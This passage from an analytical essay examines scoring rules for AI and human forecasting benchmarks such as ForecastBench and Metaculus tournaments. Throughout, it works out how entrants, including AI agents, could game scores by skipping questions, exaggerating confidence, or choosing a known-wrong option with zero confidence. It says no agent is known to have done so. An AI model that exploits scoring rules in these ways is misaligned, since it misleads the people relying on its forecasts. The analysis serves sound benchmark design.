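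Even if everyone starts on the first day, frequent updating improves a forecaster's daily average score. A person with the same judgment as the group who answers the 100-day question only on the first day scores about 0.25, while a bot with the same judgment that updates daily scores 0.15. That difference matters to a client who wants a continuously updated forecast, but it isn't evidence that the bot reasons better.

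### Early resolution and daily averages

Averaging over days brings back the problem of early resolution in a less obvious form. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. If the score covered only the days before the question resolved, a forecaster could game it by starting near 100% and lowering the forecast later.

To see why, suppose a year-long question has a 30% chance of resolving Yes, and the event will happen at mid-year if it happens at all. If the answer is Yes, the question closes after six months, and the forecasts from those months make up the whole score. If the answer is No, those forecasts make up only half the score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%, during the first six months. The average over days is not proper, even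 though the Brier score is proper for each day taken separately. IARPA's mean daily Brier score has this flaw too, because it divides by the number of days the question stayed open.

Metaculus avoids this by averaging over the whole scheduled life of the question and entering a score of zero for the time after an early resolution. The weight of each day no longer depends on the outcome, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 30% again does best by reporting 30%. But people who were right about an early event get puzzlingly small scores.

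Metaculus introduced time averaging in 2016 to reward early forecasts. Its *New scoring system* (2016) acknowledged that a last-minute forecast would therefore have very little effect on the score, however good it was.

### Scoring everyone at the same moment

Metaculus also offers spot scores, which count only the forecast standing at one specified time. By default, that is when the site reveals the crowd's forecast. Later updates don't affect this score, so a bot gains nothing by revising its answer every hour until the question closes.

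Metaculus compares its professional forecasters with its bots using spot scores, which count only the forecast standing at one chosen moment. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's own analyses, the professionals led a team of the best bots by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, 8.9 in the fourth and 17.7 in the first quarter of 2025. The professionals cannot have gained those leads by updating more often after the chosen moment. But spot scores don't measure how well either side responds to later news, which is a large part of forecasting in practice.

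Entrants can also gain by waiting under a spot score. If a question opens two weeks before the scoring moment, someone who submits in the last hour has two weeks more news than someone who answered immediately. A short window reduces this advantage but gives human forecasters less time for research.

In ForecastBench's first round, all forecasts were due on the same date, but developers received the questions 24 hours beforehand, while the superforecasters worked on them over nine days. On a question that resolved seven days after the due date, a superforecaster who answered on the first day and never revised the answer was forecasting about 16 days ahead, compared with seven or eight for a model. This would have favoured the models, though Karger and colleagues don't report how many of the human forecasts were that old.

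The data supplied with ForecastBench questions raise a similar problem. Bastani and colleagues note that, for most questions, the current value shown to forecasters is about ten days old when the forecast is due. A system that can look up the latest value therefore has about ten more days of information than one that can't, on a question that may resolve in seven days. Looking up the value is good forecasting, but an organiser who wants to compare reasoning has to give all forecasters equally recent data.

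### Forecasts a year or more ahead

Raw scores by horizon can make the distant future look easier to predict. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* analyses 47,548 human forecasts from the website PredictionBook. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.162 for forecasts of less than a year, 0.162 for one to three years, 0.149 for three to five years and 0.140 for more than five years.

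The likely explanation is that people ask different questions about the distant future. Forecasts on any one question may well improve as the outcome approaches, but the long-range questions could have been easier. The long-range forecasts were also more confident on average, and would have scored better than the short-range ones if both had been perfectly calibrated. Forecasters overestimated how often events would happen, and this bias seemed to grow with the horizon. A long-range score should therefore be compared with a baseline for the same questions and horizon, such as the base rate or a market price from the day of the forecast.

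There is very little evidence at these horizons for current AI systems. Good Judgment noted in April 2026 that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions had resolved, and that these were disproportionately the ones with the shortest horizons. FRI's July announcement of likely parity with superforecasters breaks the results down by type of question but not by horizon. Prophet Arena reports accuracy by time before resolution, but 76% of its events were sports, so the models' early lead over the market is a poor guide to their performance on events such as elections two years away.

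*AI forecasting in 2026* cites a result from the Daily Oracle benchmark that bears on longer forecasting horizons. As the models' training data aged over four years, their performance fell by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and by 11.3% on multiple-choice questions. Letting the models retrieve recent articles reduced the loss but did not remove it. This backtest measured the effect of outdated knowledge, not of forecasting further ahead. However, a model forecasting several years ahead also does not know what will happen in between, and it cannot find that information by searching.

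Short tests can show which systems use current information well and whether their probabilities are calibrated over days or weeks. A system that cannot beat the base rate a month ahead probably won't do so a year ahead. A good short-term score is weaker evidence about long-term performance, because the two require different skills. In the world-record example, a forecaster who ignored the possibility of change would look flawless over a month but do badly over three years.

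More short-range questions cannot fill this gap, and even long-range questions provide less evidence than their number suggests. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* notes that the pandemic probably affected the outcomes of many forecasts made in 2015, across a range of topics. A hundred five-year forecasts made on the same day may therefore depend on only a few large events. An organiser needs long-range forecasts from several different years so that luck with one such event does not dominate the result.

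A system that entered in July 2026 cannot have one-year results before July 2027, and by then its developer will probably have replaced it. But the one-year forecasts from ForecastBench's first round, made by superforecasters and models from 2024, came due in July 2025. Comparing those results with the same forecasters' 7-day and 30-day scores would show whether the short-term ranking held up over a year, at least for one set of questions.

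## Choosing the scoring rule

Researchers report forecasting results using several measures, and most of these can improve without any gain in skill. Before the round opens, the organiser should announce which measure will decide the ranking. Otherwise, entrants can wait for the results and quote whichever measure makes them look best.

Unlike several popular measures, the Brier score and the log score are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting honestly.

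### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%, so it ignores confidence. A forecaster who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't has perfect accuracy but, as Kučinskas and colleagues point out, a Brier Index of only 51%. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can report 100% without losing accuracy, and someone who notices that a bank's chance of failure has risen from 1% to 30% gains none by reporting it.

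Accuracy also looks high when most questions have the same answer. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight OpenAI model on questions about news events and tested it on 965 other questions, of which 28.5% resolved Yes. A forecaster who always answered No would have been right 71.5% of the time.

Paleka and colleagues accept accuracy as a sanity check on yes-or-no questions but never as the main measure. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) reports accuracy for multiple-choice questions and adds the Brier score because accuracy doesn't reflect the size of the forecast probability.

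A scoring rule can reward an agent for selecting an answer it knows is wrong. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, records only the option an agent selects on a multiple-choice question and its confidence c in that option. The Brier score, where lower is better, is (1 − c)² if the option is correct and c² if it isn't. Suppose a question has ten options and the favourite has a 30% chance. An agent that selects the favourite and honestly reports 30% has an expected score of 0.21. An agent that selects a hopeless option and reports 0% gets a perfect score of 0. It would also get a perfect log score, but its accuracy would be zero. Nothing suggests that any agent has done this. Yang and colleagues prevent it in Prophet Arena by averaging the squared errors over all of the options.

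### Calibration

To measure calibration, researchers usually sort forecasts into ten bins by probability. In each bin, they take the gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. A lower error is better, but a forecaster can get close to zero by forecasting the base rate for every question.

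Paleka and colleagues give the example of a test that asks, for each of the 100 cardinals in a conclave, whether he will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the others. The table shows their scores, with identical forecasts grouped together to measure calibration.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Brier score | Log score |
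|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0 | 0.0099 | −0.056 |
| 10% for five front-runners, about 0.5% for the rest | 0.010 | 0.0085 | −0.032 |

The first forecaster knows nothing about the cardinals but is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in a hundred became pope. The second is miscalibrated, because it gave each of the five front-runners a 10% chance and one of them, or 20%, won. But its forecast is clearly more useful, and both the Brier score and the log score rank it first.

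If the second forecaster's probabilities are right, its calibration error should shrink over many conclaves, but most tests have too few questions for that. Suppose a test has 100 independent questions, ten each with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. A forecaster who knows every chance exactly would still have a calibration error of about 0.10 through luck, because each bin contains only ten outcomes. A forecaster who answers 50% every time would have an error of about 0.03, because all 100 outcomes fall in one bin. The forecaster who always answers 50% therefore ranks higher on calibration, despite a much worse expected Brier score (0.25, compared with 0.17).

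The trick would have worked on Turtel and colleagues' questions too. In their training set, 27% of the questions resolved Yes. A forecaster that gave 27% as its answer to all 965 test questions would have had a calibration error of 0.015, while the best of their trained models had 0.043. But its Brier score would have been 0.204, worse than the score of every model they tested, including the untrained one at 0.186. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) warns that a lower calibration error does not necessarily mean a lower Brier score.

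A forecaster who games the score by repeating the base rate is easy to spot in a chart, because the forecasts cluster around one number. An organiser can also report discrimination, which is zero for such a forecaster.

Many studies measure discrimination with the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't, so 0.5 means no discrimination. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every probability doesn't change it. A forecaster can also raise it just by recognising types of question. In the earlier example with 50 even-odds questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance, a forecaster who knows only which group each question belongs to has an AUC of about 0.78. The best model in Turtel and colleagues' main comparison had an AUC of 0.75, which would be hard to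 interpret without knowing how varied that comparison's questions were.

### Confident errors and clipping

The Brier score of a single forecast can never be worse than 1, so false certainty about rare events barely worsens the expected score. The table shows the expected scores under different rules on questions where a system rounds a 1% chance down to 0%. Clipping means that the organiser replaces any forecast beyond a fixed limit with that limit before scoring it.

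| Rule | Honest 1% | Reported 0% | Cost of rounding down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |
| Log score, clipped at 1% | −0.056 | −0.056 | 0 |
| Log score, clipped at 0.1% | −0.056 | −0.070 | 0.014 |
| Log score, clipped at 0.01% | −0.056 | −0.092 | 0.036 |
| Log score, no clipping | −0.056 | minus infinity | unlimited |

If a forecaster gives an event a 0% chance and the event happens, the forecaster's average log score falls to minus infinity, however good its other forecasts were. Metaculus therefore restricts yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Turtel and colleagues used the same limits, which keep the log score from falling below about −6.9, but they acknowledge that the limits reduce the penalty for overconfidence.

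The choice of clipping limit can decide a close ranking. If a system gives zero probability to the actual outcome on one question in 300, its average log score falls by 0.015 with clipping at 1%, 0.023 at 0.1% and 0.046 at one in a million. In Turtel and colleagues' study, the best trained model beat the untrained one by 0.045. A log score is therefore hard to interpret unless its clipping limit is reported, and scores with different limits are not comparable.

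The better rule depends on how people will use the forecasts. An insurer needs to know whether a disaster has a 1% or a 0.01% chance, but the Brier score barely differs between the two. The log score can differ greatly, but its average then depends on the few rare events that happened. I expect those events to make a log-score ranking less stable on a leaderboard with a few hundred questions, so the Brier score is the safer choice for the ranking. The leaderboard should also show a clipped log score to identify forecasts that were confident but wrong.

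Since the organiser has to announce the rule, a developer can train a model on it, but doing so did not consistently help in an experiment by Turtel and colleagues. They trained five copies of the same model, each on a different strictly proper rule. The copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score (0.1648, against 0.1653 for the copy trained on the log score), and the copy trained on the log score had the best log score. However, over three further training runs for each of these two rules, the models trained on the log score did slightly better on average under both.

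Training on almost any of the rules made more difference than which rule was used. All five trained copies of the model beat the untrained model's Brier score by at least 0.013. The copy that did worst was trained on a rule that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 50%. The study covers only one model and one set of questions, but it gives no reason to keep the scoring rule secret.

### Wrongly resolved questions

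Organisers sometimes record the wrong outcome. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions mistakenly or controversially, and cite a study that used an AI search tool to resolve questions and had an error rate of 1–5%. A forecaster that expects such errors can improve its score by avoiding extreme probabilities.

Suppose the organiser records the wrong outcome on a random fraction η of questions. An event with probability p is then recorded as a Yes with probability p(1 − 2η) + η, and a strictly proper rule rewards forecasters for reporting that number instead of p. With 2% errors, the best report for an event with a 0.1% chance is about 2.1%. This incentive is large enough to matter only under the log score, where reporting 2.1% instead of 0.1% improves the expected score by 0.044. Under the Brier score, the improvement is only 0.0004.

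Paleka and colleagues work out how far a forecaster should pull back if it applies one limit to all of its forecasts. They assume that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the forecaster replaces anything below t with t and anything above 1 − t with 1 − t. Its expected log loss (the log score with the sign reversed, so lower is better) is

½ + η − t(1 + 2η) − ln(1 − t).

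This is lowest when t = 2η/(1 + 2η). With 1% errors, the forecaster should stay between about 2% and 98%, and with 5% errors, between about 9% and 91%. The gains are small on this mix of questions, about 0.0002 and 0.005 respectively, because few of the true probabilities are extreme. They would be larger on a test with many near-certain questions.

Adjusting forecasts for possible resolution errors makes them better predictions of what the organiser will record but worse predictions of what will happen. The adjusted forecasts tend to cluster at one low probability and its complement, such as 2% and 98%, although a cautious forecaster might produce the same pattern. The remedy is to have a second person check the resolutions. Checking only the surprising ones takes less work, but it corrects errors that hurt confident forecasters and leaves those that helped them. Checking a random sample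 avoids this bias and lets the organiser estimate and publish the error rate.

### The Brier Index and its correction

When the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the Brier Index in March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues wrote that it was strictly proper because it always rises when the Brier score falls. A reader objected that this isn't enough. Stretching or shifting a proper score keeps it proper, but taking its square root may not. The institute acknowledged the error, removed the claim and published an addendum dated 5 March.

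With one question, the square root of the Brier score is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so the index is the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome. Metaculus's FAQ gives this rule as an example of a score that isn't proper. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who reports 70% gets 70 points if it happens and 30 if it doesn't, for an expected index of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58. A forecaster who reports 100% gets 100 points if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, for an expected index of 70.

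Exaggeration worsens the expected Brier score but makes the result more variable, and the square root rewards variability. If the mean Brier score over a test has expected value μ and variance σ², the expected index (as a fraction) is approximately

1 − √μ + σ²/(8μ^1.5).

The last term is the reward for variability. When the questions are independent, both σ² and the reward are inversely proportional to the number of questions. The table shows the effect when every event has a 70% chance and the forecaster gives them all the same probability.

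| Questions | Expected index, honest 70% | Best report | Expected index, best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0 | 100% | 70.0 |
| 2 | 56.4 | 100% | 61.3 |
| 5 | 55.1 | 76% | 55.4 |
| 10 | 54.6 | 72% | 54.7 |
| 100 | 54.2 | 70.2% | 54.2 |

Kučinskas and colleagues also calculate that with ten questions the best report is very close to the truthful one, and ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds. Their argument assumes that the questions are largely independent. If 100 questions all resolved the same way because of one event, the forecaster would have the same incentive to misreport as with one question. ForecastBench covers many topics and horizons, so the remaining incentive is probably small, but an index calculated only on share prices over one week would be more vulnerable.

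The error did not affect ForecastBench's rankings, because the institute averages the Brier scores before converting them to the index, so a lower mean Brier score always gives a higher index. Converting each question's score before averaging would have changed the rankings. On any number of questions that each have a 70% chance of resolving yes, a forecaster who always reported 100% would then have an expected index of 70, compared with 58 for one who honestly reported 70%, even though the first forecaster's expected Brier score is worse (0.30 compared with 0.21).

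Such mistakes also occur outside AI benchmarks. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, report that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was not proper either. Contests for first place can reward exaggerated forecasts even under a proper rule, but that problem comes from the prizes.

Changing the scale also changes how large a gap looks. In April 2026, superforecasters led AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the index, which Good Judgment converts to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059. That gap can correctly be described as 4.5 index points or as an AI Brier score about 50% higher than the superforecasters'. Near the middle of the index, a 4.5-point lead, such as 54.5 to 50, means the weaker forecaster's Brier score is only about 21% higher.

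The new scale pushed back the projected date at which AI would match superforecasters by two months. The institute had drawn a straight line through the best models' Brier scores and projected parity for March 2027. A straight line through the same results on the index gave May 2027, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. Kučinskas and colleagues had no strong evidence for preferring either line. The shift was small compared with the uncertainty, as the 95% interval ran from February 2026 to January 2028 for the Brier scores and from April 2026 to May 2028 for the index.

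The Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity in July 2026, ten months before the later projection but within both intervals. The p-values behind the announcement ranged from 0.14 to 0.41, so the results did not rule out equal accuracy, but they did not establish it either.

### Metaculus's peer score

The peer score compares a forecaster's log score on a question with the average log score of everyone else who answered it:

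peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln pᵢ over the other forecasters),

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome and pᵢ is the probability another forecaster gave to it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Caro give an event chances of 80%, 60% and 40%.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Peer score if it happens | Peer score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | +49 | −90 |
| Ben | 60% | +6 | +14 |
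| Caro | 40% | −55 | +75 |

The peer scores on each question add up to zero, apart from rounding. A forecaster's answer does not affect the other forecasters' terms, so the peer score on a single question is strictly proper within the clipping limits, like the log score. Those limits keep the peer score between −691 and +691. According to Metaculus, the winning bot in spring 2026 averaged 18.9 points per question, so one worst-case error would cancel the gains from about 37 average questions.

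Ben scores above zero whatever happens. This is because the log score subtracts more points for a bad miss than it adds for an equally bold success, so forecasts in the middle of a group tend to beat the group's average score. Metaculus gives a similar explanation for why its crowd forecast, a median, usually has a positive peer score. A positive score therefore doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything the others don't.

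The score also depends on who else enters. Suppose a fourth forecaster joins and gives the event a 1% chance, and it happens. Ana's score rises from +49 to +179 and Caro's from −55 to +86, though neither changed their forecast. Their order stays the same because they answered the same question, but the size of their scores now mostly reflects the newcomer's mistake.

This makes peer scores hard to compare between seasons. The field grew from 173 bots in spring 2026 to 274 in the summer, according to Wilson. A bot whose average rose might have improved or faced weaker opponents. Metaculus also calculates a baseline score, which compares a forecast's log score with that of a 50% forecast. This score doesn't depend on the other entrants, but it does depend on how easy the questions are. Comparing bots with the same team of professionals each season would also help, as long as the professionals'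 skill stays roughly constant.

### Comparing the rules

| Measure | Strictly proper? | Worst exploit | Report beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No | Always give the more common answer | Accuracy of always giving that answer; Brier score |
| Calibration error | No | Repeat the base rate | Discrimination; number of forecasts in each bin |
| AUC | No | Recognise types of question without knowing anything about the events | AUC within each type; calibration |
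| Brier score | Yes | Claim certainty about rare events | Base-rate score; clipped log score |
| Log score | Yes, within the clipping limits | Avoid extremes to profit from wrongly resolved questions | Clipping limits; resolution error rate; Brier score |
| Brier Index | No, but nearly so over many independent questions | Exaggerate when there are few questions | Mean Brier score; number of questions; date |
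| Peer score | Yes on each question, within the clipping limits | Enter a weak field | Baseline score; who else entered |

Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. If a system leads on all three, they also recommend reporting how much information it adds to other forecasts, measured for example by its profits on a market. Publishing every forecast and outcome takes little work once the questions have resolved, and it lets readers calculate any measures that an entrant left out.

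## Dealing with skipped questions

A proper scoring rule rewards honest answers, but it doesn't settle how to treat questions that a forecaster leaves blank. In the earlier example, 50 questions are about events with a 5% chance and 50 are about events with even odds. A forecaster who knows only these base rates expects to score 0.0475 on each rare-event question and 0.25 on each even-odds question, where lower is better. Its average is 0.149 if it answers everything and 0.0475 if it skips the even-odds questions. A better forecaster who answers everything and scores 0.20 on the even-odds questions averages 0.124, so it ranks below the one that skipped them. Skipping improves the average by 0.101, about four times as much as the better forecaster's skill does.

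The 2020 essay *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* gives a rule for choosing which questions to skip. If b is the square root of an entrant's average Brier score, the entrant skips every question to which they assign a probability between b and 1 − b. For an average of 0.149, that range is 39% to 61%, where an honest answer makes the average worse whichever way the question resolves. An entrant who wants the best expected average should skip even more, because an honest forecast of p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is worse than 0.149 anywhere between 18% and 82%.

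Each round of skipping lowers the forecaster's average score, which makes more questions worth skipping. Suppose a forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it answers everything, it scores 0.167. If it drops every question on which it expects to do worse than that, it keeps 42% of the questions and scores 0.091. If it then drops every question on which it expects to do worse than 0.091, it keeps 20% of the original questions and scores 0.047. Eventually it answers only questions whose outcomes are nearly certain.

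An organiser can check for this by rescoring everyone on only the questions the skipper answered. In the first example, the better forecaster also scores 0.0475 on the rare-event questions, so the skipper's lead disappears. This check is harder when every entrant has answered a different set of questions. Bastani and colleagues explain that plain Brier rankings are unreliable in that case, so ForecastBench now statistically adjusts its scores for question difficulty.

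### Which questions people choose

*An IRT forecasting model* assumes that people choose questions strategically, favouring topics they know and events that look predictable, so their average scores would overstate their expertise. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, added data on each person's choice of questions to a statistical model of forecasting ability. They found that good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones, so the choices gave information about skill that the forecasts alone did not.

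Both can be true, since a good forecaster may answer many questions and still avoid the hardest. But the link between answering many questions and forecasting well may not hold for AI systems. People spend time on every answer, so those who answer many questions may be more committed or get more practice. A bot can answer 300 questions almost as easily as 30, and it may have left some blank only because it crashed. The link could also weaken among people if organisers rewarded them for answering more questions, because bad forecasters would then answer more too.

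The 2020 essay cites Philip Tetlock's advice to superforecasters to concentrate on questions where hard work is likely to help. That is sensible for someone with limited time, but a client usually needs an answer to a particular question, however hard it is.

### Minimum coverage and filled gaps

The simplest remedy is to require entrants to answer a minimum share of the test's questions, called the minimum coverage. On its own, this limits the gain from skipping but doesn't eliminate it. With a 95% minimum, the base-rate forecaster can skip five even-odds questions and improve its average score from 0.149 to 0.143. With an 80% minimum, it can skip 20 and score 0.1234, narrowly beating the better forecaster's 0.1238.

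Organisers can also assign a score to each skipped question. The table shows how this changes the example, assuming the crowd's forecast scores 0.0475 on the rare-event questions and 0.22 on the even-odds ones.

| Treatment of blanks | Base-rate forecaster, answers everything | Base-rate forecaster, skips the even-odds half | Better forecaster, answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.149 | 0.048 | 0.124 |
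| Filled with a 50% forecast | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.124 |
| Filled with the crowd's forecast | 0.149 | 0.134 | 0.124 |
| Given the worst possible score | 0.149 | 0.524 | 0.124 |

If the organiser fills blanks at 50%, skipping a question gives an entrant no advantage over answering 50%. ForecastBench now does this and also requires 95% coverage, according to Dominus. If the coverage rule counts questions, an entry could leave up to 25 blank in a round of 500.

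This rule penalises entrants for software faults, especially on questions that are nearly settled. Market prices on the due date had an average Brier score of 0.077 in Dominus's data. If a system forecast equally well but lost a random 5% of its answers, its score on market questions would worsen by 0.05 × (0.25 − 0.077), or about 0.009. The organiser can avoid some of these penalties by checking each file for gaps when it arrives and letting the entrant resubmit before the deadline.

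ForecastBench originally had a more generous rule. Karger and colleagues required models to answer every question and treated blanks as errors. They filled blank dataset questions with 50% and blank market questions with the source platform's crowd forecast on the due date. They acknowledged that some might find this "overly-generous", but they didn't want anyone to gain an advantage by scraping the market websites.

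Under that rule, leaving a market question blank scored better on average than copying the price in the prompt, because a blank received the due-date price, which was ten days newer. Over 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus found that the due-date price scored 0.0767 and the price in the prompt scored 0.0843 (lower is better). Blanks did even better just after the due date, because ForecastBench scored unresolved market questions against the latest crowd forecast. That forecast would usually have barely moved by then, so a blank would have scored close to a perfect 0. There is no sign that anyone exploited this, and Karger and colleagues report that the top models answered every question.

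*Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* suggests filling blanks with the crowd median in human tournaments too, arguing that this would penalise people who notice a bad crowd forecast and don't correct it. But the crowd usually forecasts better than most of its members. Metaculus found that most of its forecasters scored worse than the crowd forecast. Someone who skipped every question would therefore rank above most of those who answered.

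Filling in a skipped question with the average of the other forecasters' scores is less generous than using the score of their average forecast. The average squared error equals the squared error of the average forecast plus the variance of the forecasts. If three people give 80%, 60% and 40% to an event that happens, their Brier scores average 0.187, while their average forecast of 60% scores 0.16 (lower is better). But anyone who expects to score worse than the others' average on a question still gains by skipping it.

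Good Judgment Open had a similar weakness. Its accuracy score compared each forecaster with the median score on each day and counted zero for days without a forecast, according to *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020). In the paper's example, two people give the actual outcome only a 25% chance, one for two days and the other for one. The first scores 0.5 and the second 0.25, where lower is better.

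They proposed giving the worst possible score for every day without a forecast. Nobody would gain by staying silent, but replacing a blank with an uninformed 50% forecast would improve the score from 1 to 0.25, far more than most forecasters could gain through skill, so the ranking would mainly measure participation. In 2025, Schuler and colleagues recommended filling the gaps with 50% forecasts instead, as the section on timing described. That is also the best default for a test of AI systems, which can easily answer every question.

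### Ranking by the sum of scores

Instead of averaging, an organiser can add up each entrant's scores. This would fail with Brier scores, because a blank would add zero, the same as a perfect forecast. It works better with the Metaculus peer score, where zero means that a forecaster did as well as the average of the others. Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by the sum of these scores and gives them zero for any question they skip. This produces the same ranking as averaging each entrant's scores over all the questions in the tournament, with each blank counted as an average performance.

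In FutureEval's spring 2026 tournament, the bot futuresearch answered 51 of the 297 scored questions and winstonBot answered 137. According to Metaculus, both had average scores high enough for the top five, but they finished 41st and 21st. The table shows how coverage affected some of the bots in the top ten. Most of the question counts come from dividing the published sums by the averages.

| Bot | Questions answered | Average peer score | Sum | Rank |
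|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreeneiBot2 | 288 | 18.9 | 5,442 | 1 |
| manticAI | 293 | 16.0 | 4,690 | 4 |
| Preseen-Chestnut | 228 | 18.3 | 4,162 | 5 |
| pgodzinai | 297 | 13.5 | 4,002 | 7 |
| CumulativeBot | 246 | 16.0 | 3,942 | 8 |

CumulativeBot and manticAI had almost the same average score per question but finished four places apart. The bot pgodzinai averaged 2.5 points less than CumulativeBot but finished ahead of it because it answered 51 more questions. Futuresearch would have needed an average of 107 points per question to win with only 51 answers.

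Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their scores because a bot with a high average on few questions may just have been lucky. The winner's average had a 95% margin of error of 3.7 points. If the other bots' scores varied as much from question to question, the margin would be about 5 points for a bot with 137 answers and 9 points for one with 51. A bot that averaged 16 points over 51 questions could therefore have a true average of about 7. But its 41st place isn't a good estimate of its skill either, since it may have missed questions because it joined late or broke down. Showing each bot's average, the margin of error and the share of questions it answered beside its sum would help readers judge its skill.

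Summing scores also rewards answering more questions. A specialist who averages 20 points on 50 questions totals 1,000, while a generalist who averages 4 points on all 297 totals 1,188 and ranks higher. A bot may not need much skill to average 4 points, because forecasts near the middle of the group tend to get positive peer scores.

The points system that Metaculus used until November 2023 was proper, but forecasters gained points on average just by taking part, so their totals grew with the number of questions they answered. As Metaculus describes it, the points combined a score that ignored the other forecasters with one that compared each forecaster with the rest. The site multiplied the second score by log(1 + n/20), where n was the number of people who had made a forecast, so the multiplier was about 3.5 times as large on a question with 200 forecasters as on one with 20.

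According to the 2020 essay, a forecaster generally had to be both confident and wrong to lose points. Someone who copied the crowd median on every question could reach the top 100 within a few months. In a forum discussion, *What stands in the way of you doing more forecasting*, one user complained that the easiest way to the top was to forecast on everything: "Not well, but just to do it."

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a defence of the system, which is that Metaculus becomes more useful when people make more predictions. It also says that anyone who answers everything just for points does best by repeating the crowd forecast, which leaves it unchanged. However, this copying makes the crowd forecast appear to have more support than it does. The defence is reasonable for a site whose main product is the crowd forecast, but it doesn't make the points a good measure of individual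 skill. In a comment on the 2020 essay, someone writing on behalf of Metaculus added that the formula's complexity made it a pain to game, but people could copy the crowd without understanding the formula.

The new system has separate leaderboards for volume and for average performance. Metaculus kept summing scores for the first, partly because it wanted a score that people could reliably raise with time and effort. For the second, it first tried ranking people by their average peer score, but the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. It then required at least 30 questions, and the winners had all answered between 30 and 40. Setting a minimum did not solve the problem, because averages over fewer questions vary more and so tend to fill the top places.

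Metaculus settled on adding imaginary questions with a score of zero to bring anyone with fewer than 40 questions up to 40. Someone who averages 60 points on five questions then gets 300/40 = 7.5, while someone who averages 20 points on 40 questions keeps the 20. A few lucky answers are no longer enough to win, and nobody is excluded for missing a threshold by one question.

After 40 questions, however, skipping helps again. A forecaster who averages 20 points would lower that average by answering a question on which they expect to score 10, even if their forecast would be better than most. Metaculus acknowledged that this might discourage people from answering some questions. It considered letting forecasters decide, before their first forecast on a question, whether that question would count towards their average. The site would get more forecasts, but people could still count only the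 questions on which they expected to do well.

### Knowing when not to forecast

A system that can detect when its forecasts are unreliable, and decline to give them, is useful because its user can then ask someone else or wait for more information. Researchers call this selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived rules for weighing the harm of an error against the harm of declining to answer.

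An organiser can apply the same idea to the Brier score by giving each blank a fixed penalty c and averaging over all the questions. A forecaster that puts the probability of an event at p should then skip the question if p(1 − p) is greater than c. With a penalty of 0.09, it should skip anything between 10% and 90%. With a penalty of 0.25, it never gains by skipping, which is why filling in blanks with 50% works. If a company plans to pass hard questions to a human analyst, it could set the penalty to reflect the analyst's cost.

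A low penalty for skipping hides differences in skill. Suppose the better forecaster in the first example gets its 0.20 by answering 28% or 72% to every even-odds question. With a penalty of 0.09, both forecasters should skip the even-odds questions, which are half of the test, and the better forecaster would tie with the base-rate forecaster at 0.069.

A better test of selective prediction has entrants answer every question and rank their answers by confidence before the outcomes are known. The organiser then calculates the error on the most confident 10% of answers, the most confident 20%, and so on, and plots error against coverage. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) summarises such a curve by the area under it, with smaller areas being better. In the first example, both forecasters score 0.0475 at 50% coverage, but at full coverage the better one scores 0.124 and the other 0.149. Comparing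 forecasters at the same coverage prevents either from gaining an advantage by skipping questions.

Low error at low coverage doesn't prove that a forecaster can identify the limits of its own skill. The base-rate forecaster's error falls by two thirds when it drops the even-odds questions, although its only information is which events are rare. The organiser should therefore plot a base-rate forecaster's curve on the same questions. It could also ask entrants to rank questions by how much they expect to beat the base rate, which is closer to what a user needs to know.

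Another approach, described in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio et al., 2026), measures the gap between a model's curve and the best possible one, which comes from an imaginary oracle that ranks the forecasts by their actual errors. On yes-or-no questions, part of this gap is due to luck. If a forecaster gives ten events a 90% chance and nine happen, the oracle drops the forecast for the one that didn't, but nobody could have known in advance which one that would be.

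There appears to be little research on whether language models know when not to forecast events. Inácio et al. observe that most forecasting methods have no way to abstain. *FinAbstain* (2026) proposes a system that declines to make some financial forecasts. The results are simulated numbers that its authors made up to test their reporting, so the figures showing that the system answers 72% of cases and has the best accuracy on them are not evidence that it works.

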